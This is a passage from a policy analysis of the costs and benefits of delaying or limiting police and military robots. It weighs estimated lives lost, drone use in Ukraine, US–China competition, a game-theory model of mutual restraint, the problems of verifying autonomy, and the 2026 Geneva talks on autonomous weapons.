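Distance may also make operators quicker to shoot, because they see the suspect as a figure on a screen, and when several people watch the same screen, each may feel less responsible. But a group in a quiet room could also make calmer decisions than a frightened officer, and *Regulating Police Robots* treats the effect of distance as an open question. The effect on deaths also depends on how often police would use the robots. If confrontations with armed robots were half as likely to end in death as those with officers, but police started twice as many, the number of deaths would not change.

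American police may use force that is reasonable in the circumstances, and their policies assume an officer who is present and may be afraid. If departments kept those policies for robots, an operator in no danger could justify a shot under standards written for officers who fear for their lives.

Weapons can also misfire, and hackers could take over a robot. Human officers can make terrible mistakes too, but a software fault could cause the same mistake in every robot of the same model. The Policing Project adds that an accident with an armed robot could turn the public against unarmed ones, including those used for search and rescue. A ban on arming robots might therefore protect some of the most useful police robots from such a backlash.

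### An upper bound on lives lost

A rough calculation can estimate how many more people might die because of a year's delay. It starts with the current number of deaths in police encounters, estimates how often a robot could have arrived in time, and assumes that some of the people it reached would have lived. The example below assumes a broad procurement limit that kept all police drones out of service.

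| Input | Value | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| People killed by American police in 2025 | 1,314 | Measured |
| Share of deaths that followed a call for service | 66% | Measured |
| Share of those cases in which a drone would arrive first | 74% | Measured in one county, on other calls; a guess for the whole country |
| Share of those people who would have lived | 50% | Guess |
| **Lives lost per year of delay** | **about 320** | |

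The first two figures come from Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026). Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) reported a lower count of 1,201 a month earlier, probably because the group had not yet found every case. The lower count would reduce the result to about 290, but the share of people who would have lived matters far more. If that share were only 10%, the result would be about 64.

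Half is a very generous guess. Many of these encounters turn deadly within seconds, and an estimated 52% of the people killed had a firearm. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, a federal report on 2023, found that 39.1% of deaths from police force occurred in a house or apartment, where a drone's camera could show little. Many American agencies already fly such drones and would keep them under a limit on new purchases.

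A drone seems most likely to help someone in a mental health crisis, like the man with the stick. In 2025, police responding to calls for service killed 231 people who had shown symptoms of mental or behavioural health problems. If drones had reached 74% of these people before officers did, and half of those they reached had lived, drones would have saved about 85 lives.

A ban on arming robots would lead to far fewer deaths. Ground robots can usually arrive in time only if the person stays in one place, so the 39.1% of deaths that occur in homes is a reasonable starting point. Applying that share to 2025 gives about 514 deaths. Suppose a robot could have arrived in time in a quarter of these cases, and that in a quarter of those, an armed robot would have saved someone an unarmed one could not. Both fractions are guesses. The ban would then lead to about 32 additional deaths a year, though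 it might instead save lives if armed robots made police use force more often.

None of these numbers is a strict maximum. They leave out planned raids, where police could use a robot, and crime victims whom faster help might save. They also leave out police officers, although attackers have killed roughly 45 to 75 American officers a year recently, by the FBI's count. Future robots might be much better than today's.

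The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on how quickly police adopt drones once it ends. Suppose police would otherwise have adopted drones steadily over five years, starting from none, and that full adoption would save 320 lives a year. If a two-year delay pushed adoption back by two years, drones would eventually save about 640 fewer lives. If police instead caught up as soon as the delay ended, the loss would be only the 128 or so lives that drones would have saved during those two years. Catching up quickly would therefore reduce the harm to public safety, but it would also reduce the time gained for safeguards.

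## What delay would cost in military strength against China

A country that held back military robots could lose a war that it might otherwise have won or prevented. For the United States, the war usually discussed is one with China over Taiwan. Most of the evidence on what robots add to an army comes from Ukraine, which has used them against Russia on a huge scale but has left little of the fighting to machines that act alone.

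### What drones do in Ukraine

Aerial drones now cause most of the casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war, though no neutral body has counted them. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January 2026 that drones caused 70–80% of deaths and injuries on both sides, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Latvia is not fighting, but it is a NATO member that supports Ukraine. Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* that the Ukrainian General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or badly wounded in September and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70%, to drones.

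Ukrainian politicians give higher numbers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January that drones destroyed over 80% of Russian targets, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister who wants Ukraine to build an "Army of Robots", said drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

Ukrainian counts may be too high, because units earn points for verified kills and exchange the points for equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has video of each of the 302,000 Russian casualties it attributes to drones between January and late October, or about 31,000 a month. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), from CSIS, a Washington research institute, estimates Russian casualties from all causes at 30,000 to 34,000 a month in 2026. Both figures can be right only if drones caused nearly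 all the casualties or Russian losses rose later in the year.

The ratio of losses is the best evidence of drones' military value. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered two or three casualties for each Ukrainian one for much of the war, and nearly eight in the first half of 2026, largely because of Ukraine's drones. Russia's habit of sending small groups of poorly trained infantry across open ground also contributed. But drones have not given either side quick victories. The main offensives advanced 50 to 90 metres a day, and the Latvian report concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely.

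### Most of these machines have pilots

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine were mostly remote-controlled and did not work together. The casualty figures therefore show the value of cheap flying weapons much more than the value of autonomy.

Autonomy is growing, mainly because radio links are easy to jam. The Hornet, a $6,000 attack drone with a range of up to 150 km, uses AI to recognise targets, reject decoys and steer the last part of its flight without a satellite connection. Ground robots are less autonomous. In November 2026 UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reported that one had driven itself nearly 20 km, which the unit operating it called a world first. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand, and the robot chose no targets.

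Remotely controlled ground robots are already used in combat. On 14 April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only ground robots and aerial drones, without losses, but he gave no further details, Voice of America reported. The claim seems to rest on an attack from the previous summer, which Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes from a video. Small wagons carrying 66 pounds of explosives each drove towards a trench, an aerial drone dropped a bomb, and one wagon blew itself up. Two Russians held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender and walked to the Ukrainian lines. The unit's commander called it the first capture of its kind, but *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes that claim as hard to corroborate.

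Robots can take a trench more easily than they can hold it. Ukrainian officers say one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in late 2025, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours (Kirichenko, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, 2026). Robert Tollast of RUSI, a British defence institute, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry. In autumn 2026 Ukraine used many ground robots in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in which its commander says it retook 277 square kilometres. The military analyst Mick Ryan stresses in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026) that the robots supported infantry and did not replace it. Pro-Russian channels say that an assault by 28 robots soon afterwards failed completely, but Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) found no confirmation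 from Ukraine.

Robots carry supplies far more often than they attack, with 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October alone. The army corps behind Vivaldi says unmanned systems perform 90% of frontline evacuations, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*. That is hard to believe, since UA.News puts ground robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. The two figures may count different things, but Ukraine also hopes to sell its robots abroad, which may be a reason to exaggerate.

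Ukraine still needs soldiers despite these machines. In July 2025, Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää* quoted a captain as saying that ground robots had so far reduced risk but not the number of personnel, because each robot needs a crew. The unit that captured the trench hoped to replace a third of its infantry with robots in 2026, but these would still need operators and mechanics, who can also refuse orders.

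### What China and the United States make and buy

China is the world's largest drone manufacturer. According to a 2025 article in War on the Rocks, quoted by Lendon, Zhuang and Chang (2026) in *US experience fighting Iran offers lessons for China, experts say*, its civilian factories could retool in under a year and then make a billion armed drones annually. This estimate of capacity is extraordinarily high. Russia launched 301,000 first-person-view drones (small craft that a pilot flies through a camera) in one month of mid-2026, and Ukraine launched about 50% more, according to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet that took the ratio from Ukraine's commander-in-chief. At that rate, Ukraine would use about 5.4 million a year. Even if the Chinese estimate were a hundred times too high, China could make almost twice that number.

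American production is much smaller. In late 2025 the US Army said it was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. At Ukraine's launch rate, 50,000 drones would last less than four days. China also leads in civilian robotics. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States.

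The Pentagon wants to catch up by spending $53.6 billion in fiscal 2027 on all its unmanned systems, including training and maintenance. That money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million the year before (Task & Purpose, *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*). The group handles larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats, while a separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small drones (Verkkouutiset, *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*). An earlier programme, Replicator, ran into unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks (The Cipher Brief, *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*).

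Congress now looks unlikely to approve most of this money. Senator Chris Coons said on 23 November that Congress is "out of time" to pass it (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). Senate appropriators have proposed about $92 billion more than the ordinary defence request, but the increase would fund munitions, ships and much else as well as drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress requires steady annual increases rather than one-time infusions.

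China publishes no comparable figure for spending on autonomy. Its army has invested for years in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones, and has relied heavily on drones in simulated invasions of Taiwan, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*. It may not use them well, as ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that its existing investments distort what it learns from the war in Ukraine.

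Lilly Min-Chen Lee and Kateryna Bondar studied more than 90 Chinese documents for CSIS to see how quickly China's army learns from the war in Ukraine. Chinese specialists typically published research on a new battlefield tactic within about four months, but visible changes to training, equipment or organisation took a year or more, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc biến chiến trường Ukraine thành “giáo trình sống”* (2026). They also found a unit of the People's Armed Police, China's internal security force, training with first-person-view drones, so lessons from the war are already reaching a force that China can use against its own people.

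### The case against waiting

The argument from speed is that an army that decides more slowly loses even if its decisions are better. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if rivals fielded "Terminators" whose decisions were faster but bad. *Ukraine's Drone War*, a 2026 Hudson Institute report by Kasapoğlu, already describes the fighting in Ukraine as a battle at machine speed. But speed matters more for some tasks than others. Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since the 1980s because people are too slow to stop several at once, whereas a robot that guards a warehouse gains little from deciding in a millisecond. Scharre thinks the pace of war in general could take decades to exceed human control.

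The number of weapons and soldiers a country can field is a better reason for haste. A drone that costs $100,000 can destroy a radar worth millions, as Iran has shown, and a country with too few interceptors runs out of them. Robots also let commanders defend dangerous positions without putting soldiers there. If the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses had stayed at 2.5 to 1, 30,000 Russian casualties a month would have meant about 12,000 Ukrainian casualties. At 8 to 1, there would be about 3,750. Drones don't account for the whole difference, but even half of it would be more than 4,000 casualties a month.

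Taiwan strengthens the case, because drones have mostly helped defenders in Ukraine and China would be the attacker. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has proposed a "wall of drones" in and above the Taiwan Strait, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Irańskie drony zaskoczyły Amerykanów. Teraz Tajwan obawia się Chin*. Thousands of cheap machines could attack the ships and aircraft carrying Chinese troops. Taiwan seems poorly prepared, since a government watchdog called its military's defences against drones "ineffective". However, the strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so the short-range drones that dominate in Ukraine could not cross it. A war there would need longer-range drones and boats, which are more expensive and would have to find moving ships, perhaps without a working radio link. Such a war may favour real autonomy more than the war in Ukraine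 has.

### Why more autonomy might disappoint

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that AI succeeds in business because business offers plenty of data, clear goals and stable rules. He finds that war lacks most of eight conditions, drawn from work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, that favour automation by machine learning. In war, inputs and outputs are poorly defined, each conflict differs from the last, goals are contested, and the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour. Only tolerance for error seems easier to find, except in nuclear operations and hostage rescues.

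He also recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could write reliable software for a battle against unknown weapons and decoys when the system could not be tested under realistic conditions. In earlier wars, programmers had fixed such software in the field, but a missile attack would be over in 30 to 90 minutes.

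Some of Lindsay's argument is out of date, because he wrote when ChatGPT was new and AI has since become far better at long chains of reasoning. Ukraine has also recorded huge numbers of strikes on video over years of war, which has created some of the conditions he thought were missing. The Hornet's narrow task, recognising a vehicle from the air, suits machine learning well. But the first weeks of a war over Taiwan would not offer the same opportunity to learn, because neither side would have data from an earlier war over the island.

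Lindsay's point about organisations has held up better. An army has to decide who may launch, who supplies the data and who repairs the machines before automation helps it. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military, similarly said on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that drones are of little use to an army without units organised to fight with them. This weakens the case for buying a large fleet quickly, but it makes a long delay more damaging, because an army that buys no robots for two years may lose two years of learning how to use them.

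Robots also create new military vulnerabilities. In autumn 2026 someone slowed Ukraine's Starshield satellite service, which grounded drones that strike 50 to 300 km behind the front. *What happens if the robot army is defeated?*, in Responsible Statecraft, warns that an enemy might disable a networked force by cyberattack before the force left its base. More onboard autonomy would let drones operate without a satellite link, but it would not protect them from such a cyberattack.

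### Five seconds for a human decision

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants to keep autonomous weapons but slow their decisions slightly. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of self-driving cars. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not understand the situation, and they gained little from having more than about seven. Studies of soldiers telling friend from foe suggest that delays of around ten seconds start to do harm.

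The rule would exempt defences against incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it. ARI admits that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against a Chinese or Russian system without one. For most attacks on ships or vehicles, though, the delay would be tiny compared with the minutes or hours a drone spends in flight.

It is less clear how much judgment an operator could exercise in five seconds. In 2003 an American Patriot crew had just under ten seconds before their missile hit a British Tornado jet, and nobody stopped it. An operator who reviewed one target every five seconds could approve 720 an hour, and if the review windows overlapped, the delay would not limit the number at all. The rule would therefore also have to require a person's approval and let each person review only one target at a time. The minimum delay for domestic use could be much longer, without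 waivers, because police do not have to decide faster than a foreign army.

### How a limit at home could weaken defence

A limit on domestic deployment would not reduce the number of robots available for a war over Taiwan. The direct loss would be in defending against threats inside the country. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with over 100 drones launched from trucks deep inside Russia, and China could try something similar in America. A limit on autonomous force against people could still allow machines that shoot down drones, so careful drafting would avoid most of this loss.

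The indirect losses depend on how much the armed forces gain from robots that police and other domestic forces would use without the delay. The loss from smaller orders is the easiest to estimate. If 1,000 American police agencies each spent $260,000 a year on drones, as Minnetonka does, the total would be $260 million, or 0.5% of the Pentagon's request. A limit on autonomous coercive systems would affect almost none of these purchases.

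Domestic orders could grow as robots improve. In many industries, unit costs fall by roughly 20% whenever total output doubles. At that rate, if domestic buyers would have added 10% to the output of military robots, losing them would make each robot about 3% more expensive. If they would have doubled output, the increase would be 25%. Domestic orders that large seem unlikely while the Pentagon is planning to spend tens of billions of dollars, but they are possible for a few products. A broad ban on police purchases could also hurt small drone makers that rely on police orders between military contracts, particularly if Congress does not fund the Pentagon's request.

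The loss of training data would probably be small. Police robots collect data on stairwells, doorways and American streets, which would help in urban combat but not in finding a landing ship. Unarmed police robots and civilian machines could keep collecting most of this data. The data that only a coercive robot can collect, such as how people react when it blocks or grabs them, would be most useful for occupying a city.

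Operating experience matters more in war, but domestic use is a poor source of it. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes Russia testing available AI tools in combat and then expanding what works. American forces can learn on training grounds and abroad, as they did when they first used a copy of Iran's Shahed drone against Iran in March 2026. A limit on domestic use would cause a serious loss of experience only if it also banned military exercises at home.

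Engineers are the hardest to replace. Tollast argues in RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* that quick changes to weapons depend on engineering skill that a country builds over years. But a ban on robots that coerce people at home would still leave engineers work on civilian robots and on military robots for use abroad. The ban might also attract some engineers. Anthropic's refusal and the protests at Google suggest that part of the industry would work on defence more willingly under firm legal limits, though no survey seems to have tested this.

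The estimates in the table are judgments based on this evidence, not measurements.

| Link | Ban on autonomous coercion at home | Ban on all new police robots | Ban on all new military robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Under 1% of military demand today | About 0.5% today, more for small drone makers | Nearly all military demand |
| Training data | Very little | Some data on streets and buildings | Most data from combat |
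| Operating experience | Little, if exercises continue | Little | Nearly all, once existing machines wear out |
| Engineers | Almost none, perhaps a gain | A few, mostly at small companies | Many, and years to rebuild |

Through these links combined, the armed forces might lose the equivalent of 1% or 2% of their robot programme under the first ban, and perhaps 5% under the second. Even if those guesses are several times too low, the armed forces would lose less than they would from one failed budget request.

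A ban on all new military robots is far more dangerous. Under such a ban, Ukraine would have had to replace drones, which cause most Russian casualties, with artillery and infantry, both of which it lacks. The United States has more aircraft and missiles to use instead, but a two-year ban could leave it without large numbers of cheap drones while China expanded its own supply. A ban on autonomy that still allowed remote control would be less dangerous than a ban on all new robots, but more dangerous than the first option. It would have done Ukraine little harm until recently, but the harm would grow each year as jamming improves, especially over the Taiwan Strait.

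## Whether one country's restraint would last

A ban on new military robots would be much less dangerous for the United States if China kept to the same ban. Limits on police robots hardly depend on China, because American police do not have to fight Chinese police. Military and police restraint would therefore break down for different reasons, and a treaty that kept both countries to the military ban might do nothing to preserve the limits on police robots.

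### Military robots as a game between two countries

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to deploy autonomous military robots. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for each country, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If two rival countries both hold back from deploying military robots, they save money and avoid a war in which machines might escalate the fighting faster than people could stop it. If only one holds back, the other gains a military advantage and leaves it in danger.

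If they choose only once, A does better by deploying, whatever B does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B deploys. The same is true for B, so both deploy and score 2, although each would score 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each country still gains a point by breaking its promise.

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in an opinion essay that simple game theory suggests Russia and China will feel compelled to develop AI that makes lethal decisions on its own, because they fear the United States will get it first.

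But countries can respond to what a rival did last year. Suppose A and B choose again every year, and each holds back until it discovers that the other has deployed, then deploys forever. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. If *w* is 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 points today, and a point the year after is worth 0.81. A government may have a low *w* because it is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will survive until next year.

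If both countries hold back forever, each scores 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). If a cheater's rival finds out after one year, the cheater scores 4 in that year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Holding back is at least as good if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5.

If the rival needs three years to find out, the cheater scores 4 in each of those years and 2 in each year afterwards. The same steps give 3 ≥ 4 − 2*w*³, so *w*³ must be at least 0.5 and *w* at least about 0.79.

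A country that cheats gets one point more each year until its rival notices, and one point less each year after that. Slower detection gives it more years of gain and delays the losses, which count for less the later they come.

| Years to detect cheating | Lowest weight on next year at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

For example, a government might value next year 5% less than this year and see a 20% chance each year that the arrangement will collapse for unrelated reasons. The weight it gives next year would be 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of the weight it gives this year. It would keep its promise if the rival could detect cheating within two years, but not if detection took three.

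Even a government that gives the future enough weight may not hold back, because if both countries deploy every year, neither has a reason to stop. The result also depends on how much a country gains by deploying alone. If a lone deployer scored 10 instead of 4, the lowest weight that could sustain restraint would be 0.875 with detection after one year and about 0.96 with detection after three. If robots let one side win a war over Taiwan outright, the loser might have no later chance to punish it.

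Another assumption of the game is that each country watches the other and reacts. Paul Scharre told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that military AI was not an arms race, because the US military was spending only about 1% of its budget on AI. He thought inertia shaped the defence budget more than strategy did. He gave the 1% figure before the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for unmanned systems, but Congress's reluctance to fund that request suggests he still has a point. If he is right, Chinese restraint would change American purchases less than it does in the game.

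### Rulers who fear their own soldiers

Hill and Gerras give two further reasons why Russia and China might want autonomous weapons. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, so they will have fewer people to recruit. Their rulers also have to worry about their own armies. Autonomous weapons would give these rulers more central control over operations and make them less dependent on soldiers who might challenge them.

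The essay offers no data on whether rulers buy robots to prevent mutinies, but it is easy to see why one might. In June 2023, mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group mutinied and drove to within about 200 km of Moscow, and most regular units did little to stop them. This doesn't show that Russia buys robots for that reason. An autocrat might also worry that robots would give dangerous power to the engineers and officers who control the software.

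An autocrat who wants robots so that he needs his soldiers less still has that reason when a rival country holds back. Suppose this benefit gives him a bonus of *b* points in every year he deploys robots, whatever his rival does. With detection after one year, he holds back only if 3 ≥ 4 + *b* − 2*w*, so *w* must be at least (1 + *b*)/2. A bonus of half a point raises the lowest weight at which he holds back from 0.5 to 0.75. If the bonus is more than one point, he prefers both countries deploying to neither doing so, and no amount of patience makes him hold back.

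A democracy that values soldiers' ability to refuse orders might offer an autocrat a treaty that protects this check in both countries. If the autocrat sees the check as a drawback, an agreement would have to give him something else he wants, such as trade or limits on American missiles.

### Police robots and pressure from inside

For police robots, the scores hardly depend on what the rival does. Suppose the American public scores a country without coercive police robots at 3 and a country with them at 2. If China equips its police with robots, that does not make American streets more dangerous or Congress easier to close. The scores stay at about 3 and 2, so the United States should hold back whether or not China does, even without a treaty.

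A president who wants to stay in power illegally might rate holding back at 3 and deploying at 4. A Chinese ban on police robots would not change those scores much either. A treaty would therefore do little to encourage restraint, whether the public or the ruler controls the decision.

Large Chinese orders for police robots would make the machines cheaper for everyone. A Chinese government that no longer needed human police might also be harder to overthrow and so remain a rival for longer, but American police robots would not solve that problem.

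Pressure to abandon restraint comes from inside the country, from rulers who want obedient forces, agencies that want faster responses or fewer injured officers, and companies that want orders. Lobbying on behalf of police narrowed North Dakota's ban on armed drones, and the drone maker Skydio offered Minneapolis a free trial. These pressures would exist even if no other country had police robots, and they can lead a country to repeal its own limits.

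Military competition still matters, because if an army buys robots out of fear of a rival, a ruler could also use them at home. China's choices would make a limit on domestic deployment easier to break, though no less worthwhile.

A ruler may also use foreign competition to justify deploying robots at home. "China is doing it" is a serious argument for buying robots that could sink a landing ship but a poor one for having robots guard parliament. Many voters might still accept the second use in a crisis.

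### Why cheating is hard to see

Autonomy is harder to inspect than a missile silo because it is software. The same drone might fly under a pilot's control one day and choose its own targets the next, after an update. Some weapons can make that change without an update. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that American warships have missile defences with an automated mode that people can activate. An inspector who found that mode switched off would learn little about how the crew would use it in a war.

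Inspecting the code would not help much. A country would be reluctant to show it, because an enemy could study it for ways to fool the weapon, and technicians could install a different version after the inspectors left. Inspectors could jam a drone's radio link to see whether it still attacked a target. If it did, they would know it could work alone, but if it didn't, they could not rule that out, because the owner might have loaded weaker software for the test.

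Observers also disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons have already been used in war. Experts say there is no evidence yet that anyone is using them to kill, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few places. The Turkish broadcaster A News notes that public information does not always show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. This disagreement about weapons used openly in combat suggests that three years may be an optimistic estimate for detecting secret ones.

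Armed and civilian robots also look alike. A satellite image of a humanoid factory would not show whether the machines were going to warehouses or to riot police. The robot dog that carried a rifle in Cambodia looked like a commercial model.

False alarms could also end the arrangement. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one country wrongly decides the other has cheated, and that the arrangement then ends for good. With detection after one year, the lowest weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. Countries could reduce this risk by asking for an explanation before responding, but that would give a real cheater more time.

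### What inspectors could count

Inspectors can count large machines. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited NATO and the Soviet bloc to 20,000 tanks each in Europe and also capped their armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Inspectors visited bases, and countries destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. The treaty lost its force as relations worsened, and Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

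A similar treaty could cap armed ground vehicles, large drones and uncrewed boats regardless of how autonomous they were. It would also limit some useful remote-controlled machines, but inspectors could check compliance. It would not work for small drones, which Ukraine uses by the million and people can assemble in basement workshops.

Counting an army's control stations might help show how autonomous its drones are. Suppose an army has 500 stations, each of which lets one person fly one drone, and it launches 5,000 drones together in an exercise. At least 4,500 of them must be flying without a pilot. Those drones might not be choosing their own targets, but the army would need to explain how they were controlled. An army could hide extra stations, though, because a small drone needs little more than goggles and a handheld controller.

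Counting police and soldiers might be a more informative way to monitor robotic enforcement. A government that halved its police and army while keeping the same control over its territory would probably be relying on machines. Payrolls and barracks are harder to hide than software. But this sign would come late, and a ruler could keep paying human soldiers who were no longer needed.

A limit on police robots has the advantage of not depending on what a rival does, so foreign inspectors don't have to verify it. A country's own auditors, courts and journalists can count the machines and demand documents that no government would show to an enemy.

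### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol, and they last adopted one in 2003.

In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using this work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

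Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's members to start negotiating an agreement on these weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The resolution cannot force the CCW to act. Many of the 163 countries in favour have no autonomous weapons to give up, so the five votes against are better evidence of whether restraint would spread to the countries building them.

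The CCW's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Campaigners wanted a binding protocol after one year of negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, had suggested 2028 instead. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and planned to take five years to draft them.

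On the first day of the talks on AI weapons, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. By the last night, the majority had given up its demand for a protocol in the hope of a compromise. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold blames both countries, and his publisher, Lex International, campaigns for binding rules. But diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a consensus, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

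Under the final mandate, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028 and, in 2028, recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to A News. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

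Even if states agreed on a protocol on autonomous weapons, it would take effect late. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers entered into force almost three years after its adoption. At that pace, an autonomous weapons protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031.

China's position is more open than Russia's. Antena 3 lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. But in 2022 China proposed to prohibit only weapons that combined several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started. An army could avoid such a ban by adding a stop button, so China's support may commit it to little.

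The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Antena 3 says that Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law, while International Business Times UK lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one.

The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, perhaps through the UN General Assembly, where Russia has no veto. There is a precedent from 2008, when countries negotiated a ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. But a treaty without the main military powers leaves its members in the same position as a country that holds back alone. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they could no longer do without mines, and all five had left the treaty by the end of February 2026.

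In a war over Taiwan, an understanding between the United States and China might matter more than a treaty with 128 parties. The United States said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva talks. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check whether either country complied.

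### Why a weapons treaty may not reach the police

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the president of the Geneva conference, Julien Thöni, as saying that the new work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit "under international humanitarian law", which is the law of armed conflict. The CCW's rules on scope exclude "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots", so a protocol would probably not have applied to the troops Yoon sent to South Korea's parliament. It would apply during a civil war, but by then a ruler might already have used his robots to close parliament and arrest his opponents.

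The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement, including riot control. If negotiators copied this approach for robots, a government could keep police robots that its army could not use abroad.

The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let each country assign up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles to internal security forces without counting them towards its limit. Any above that number counted, so that a government could not evade the limit by moving army vehicles to its police. A treaty on robots could include a similar rule, although it too would be meant to protect other countries rather than the population at home.

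A ban on making or owning certain weapons would protect people at home better than a ban on using them in war. If a treaty forbade countries to build such weapons, the army would have none to pass on to the police. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. But the major military powers would resist a production ban even more strongly than a limit on use, and such a ban might not cover unarmed robots that block a door.

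### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

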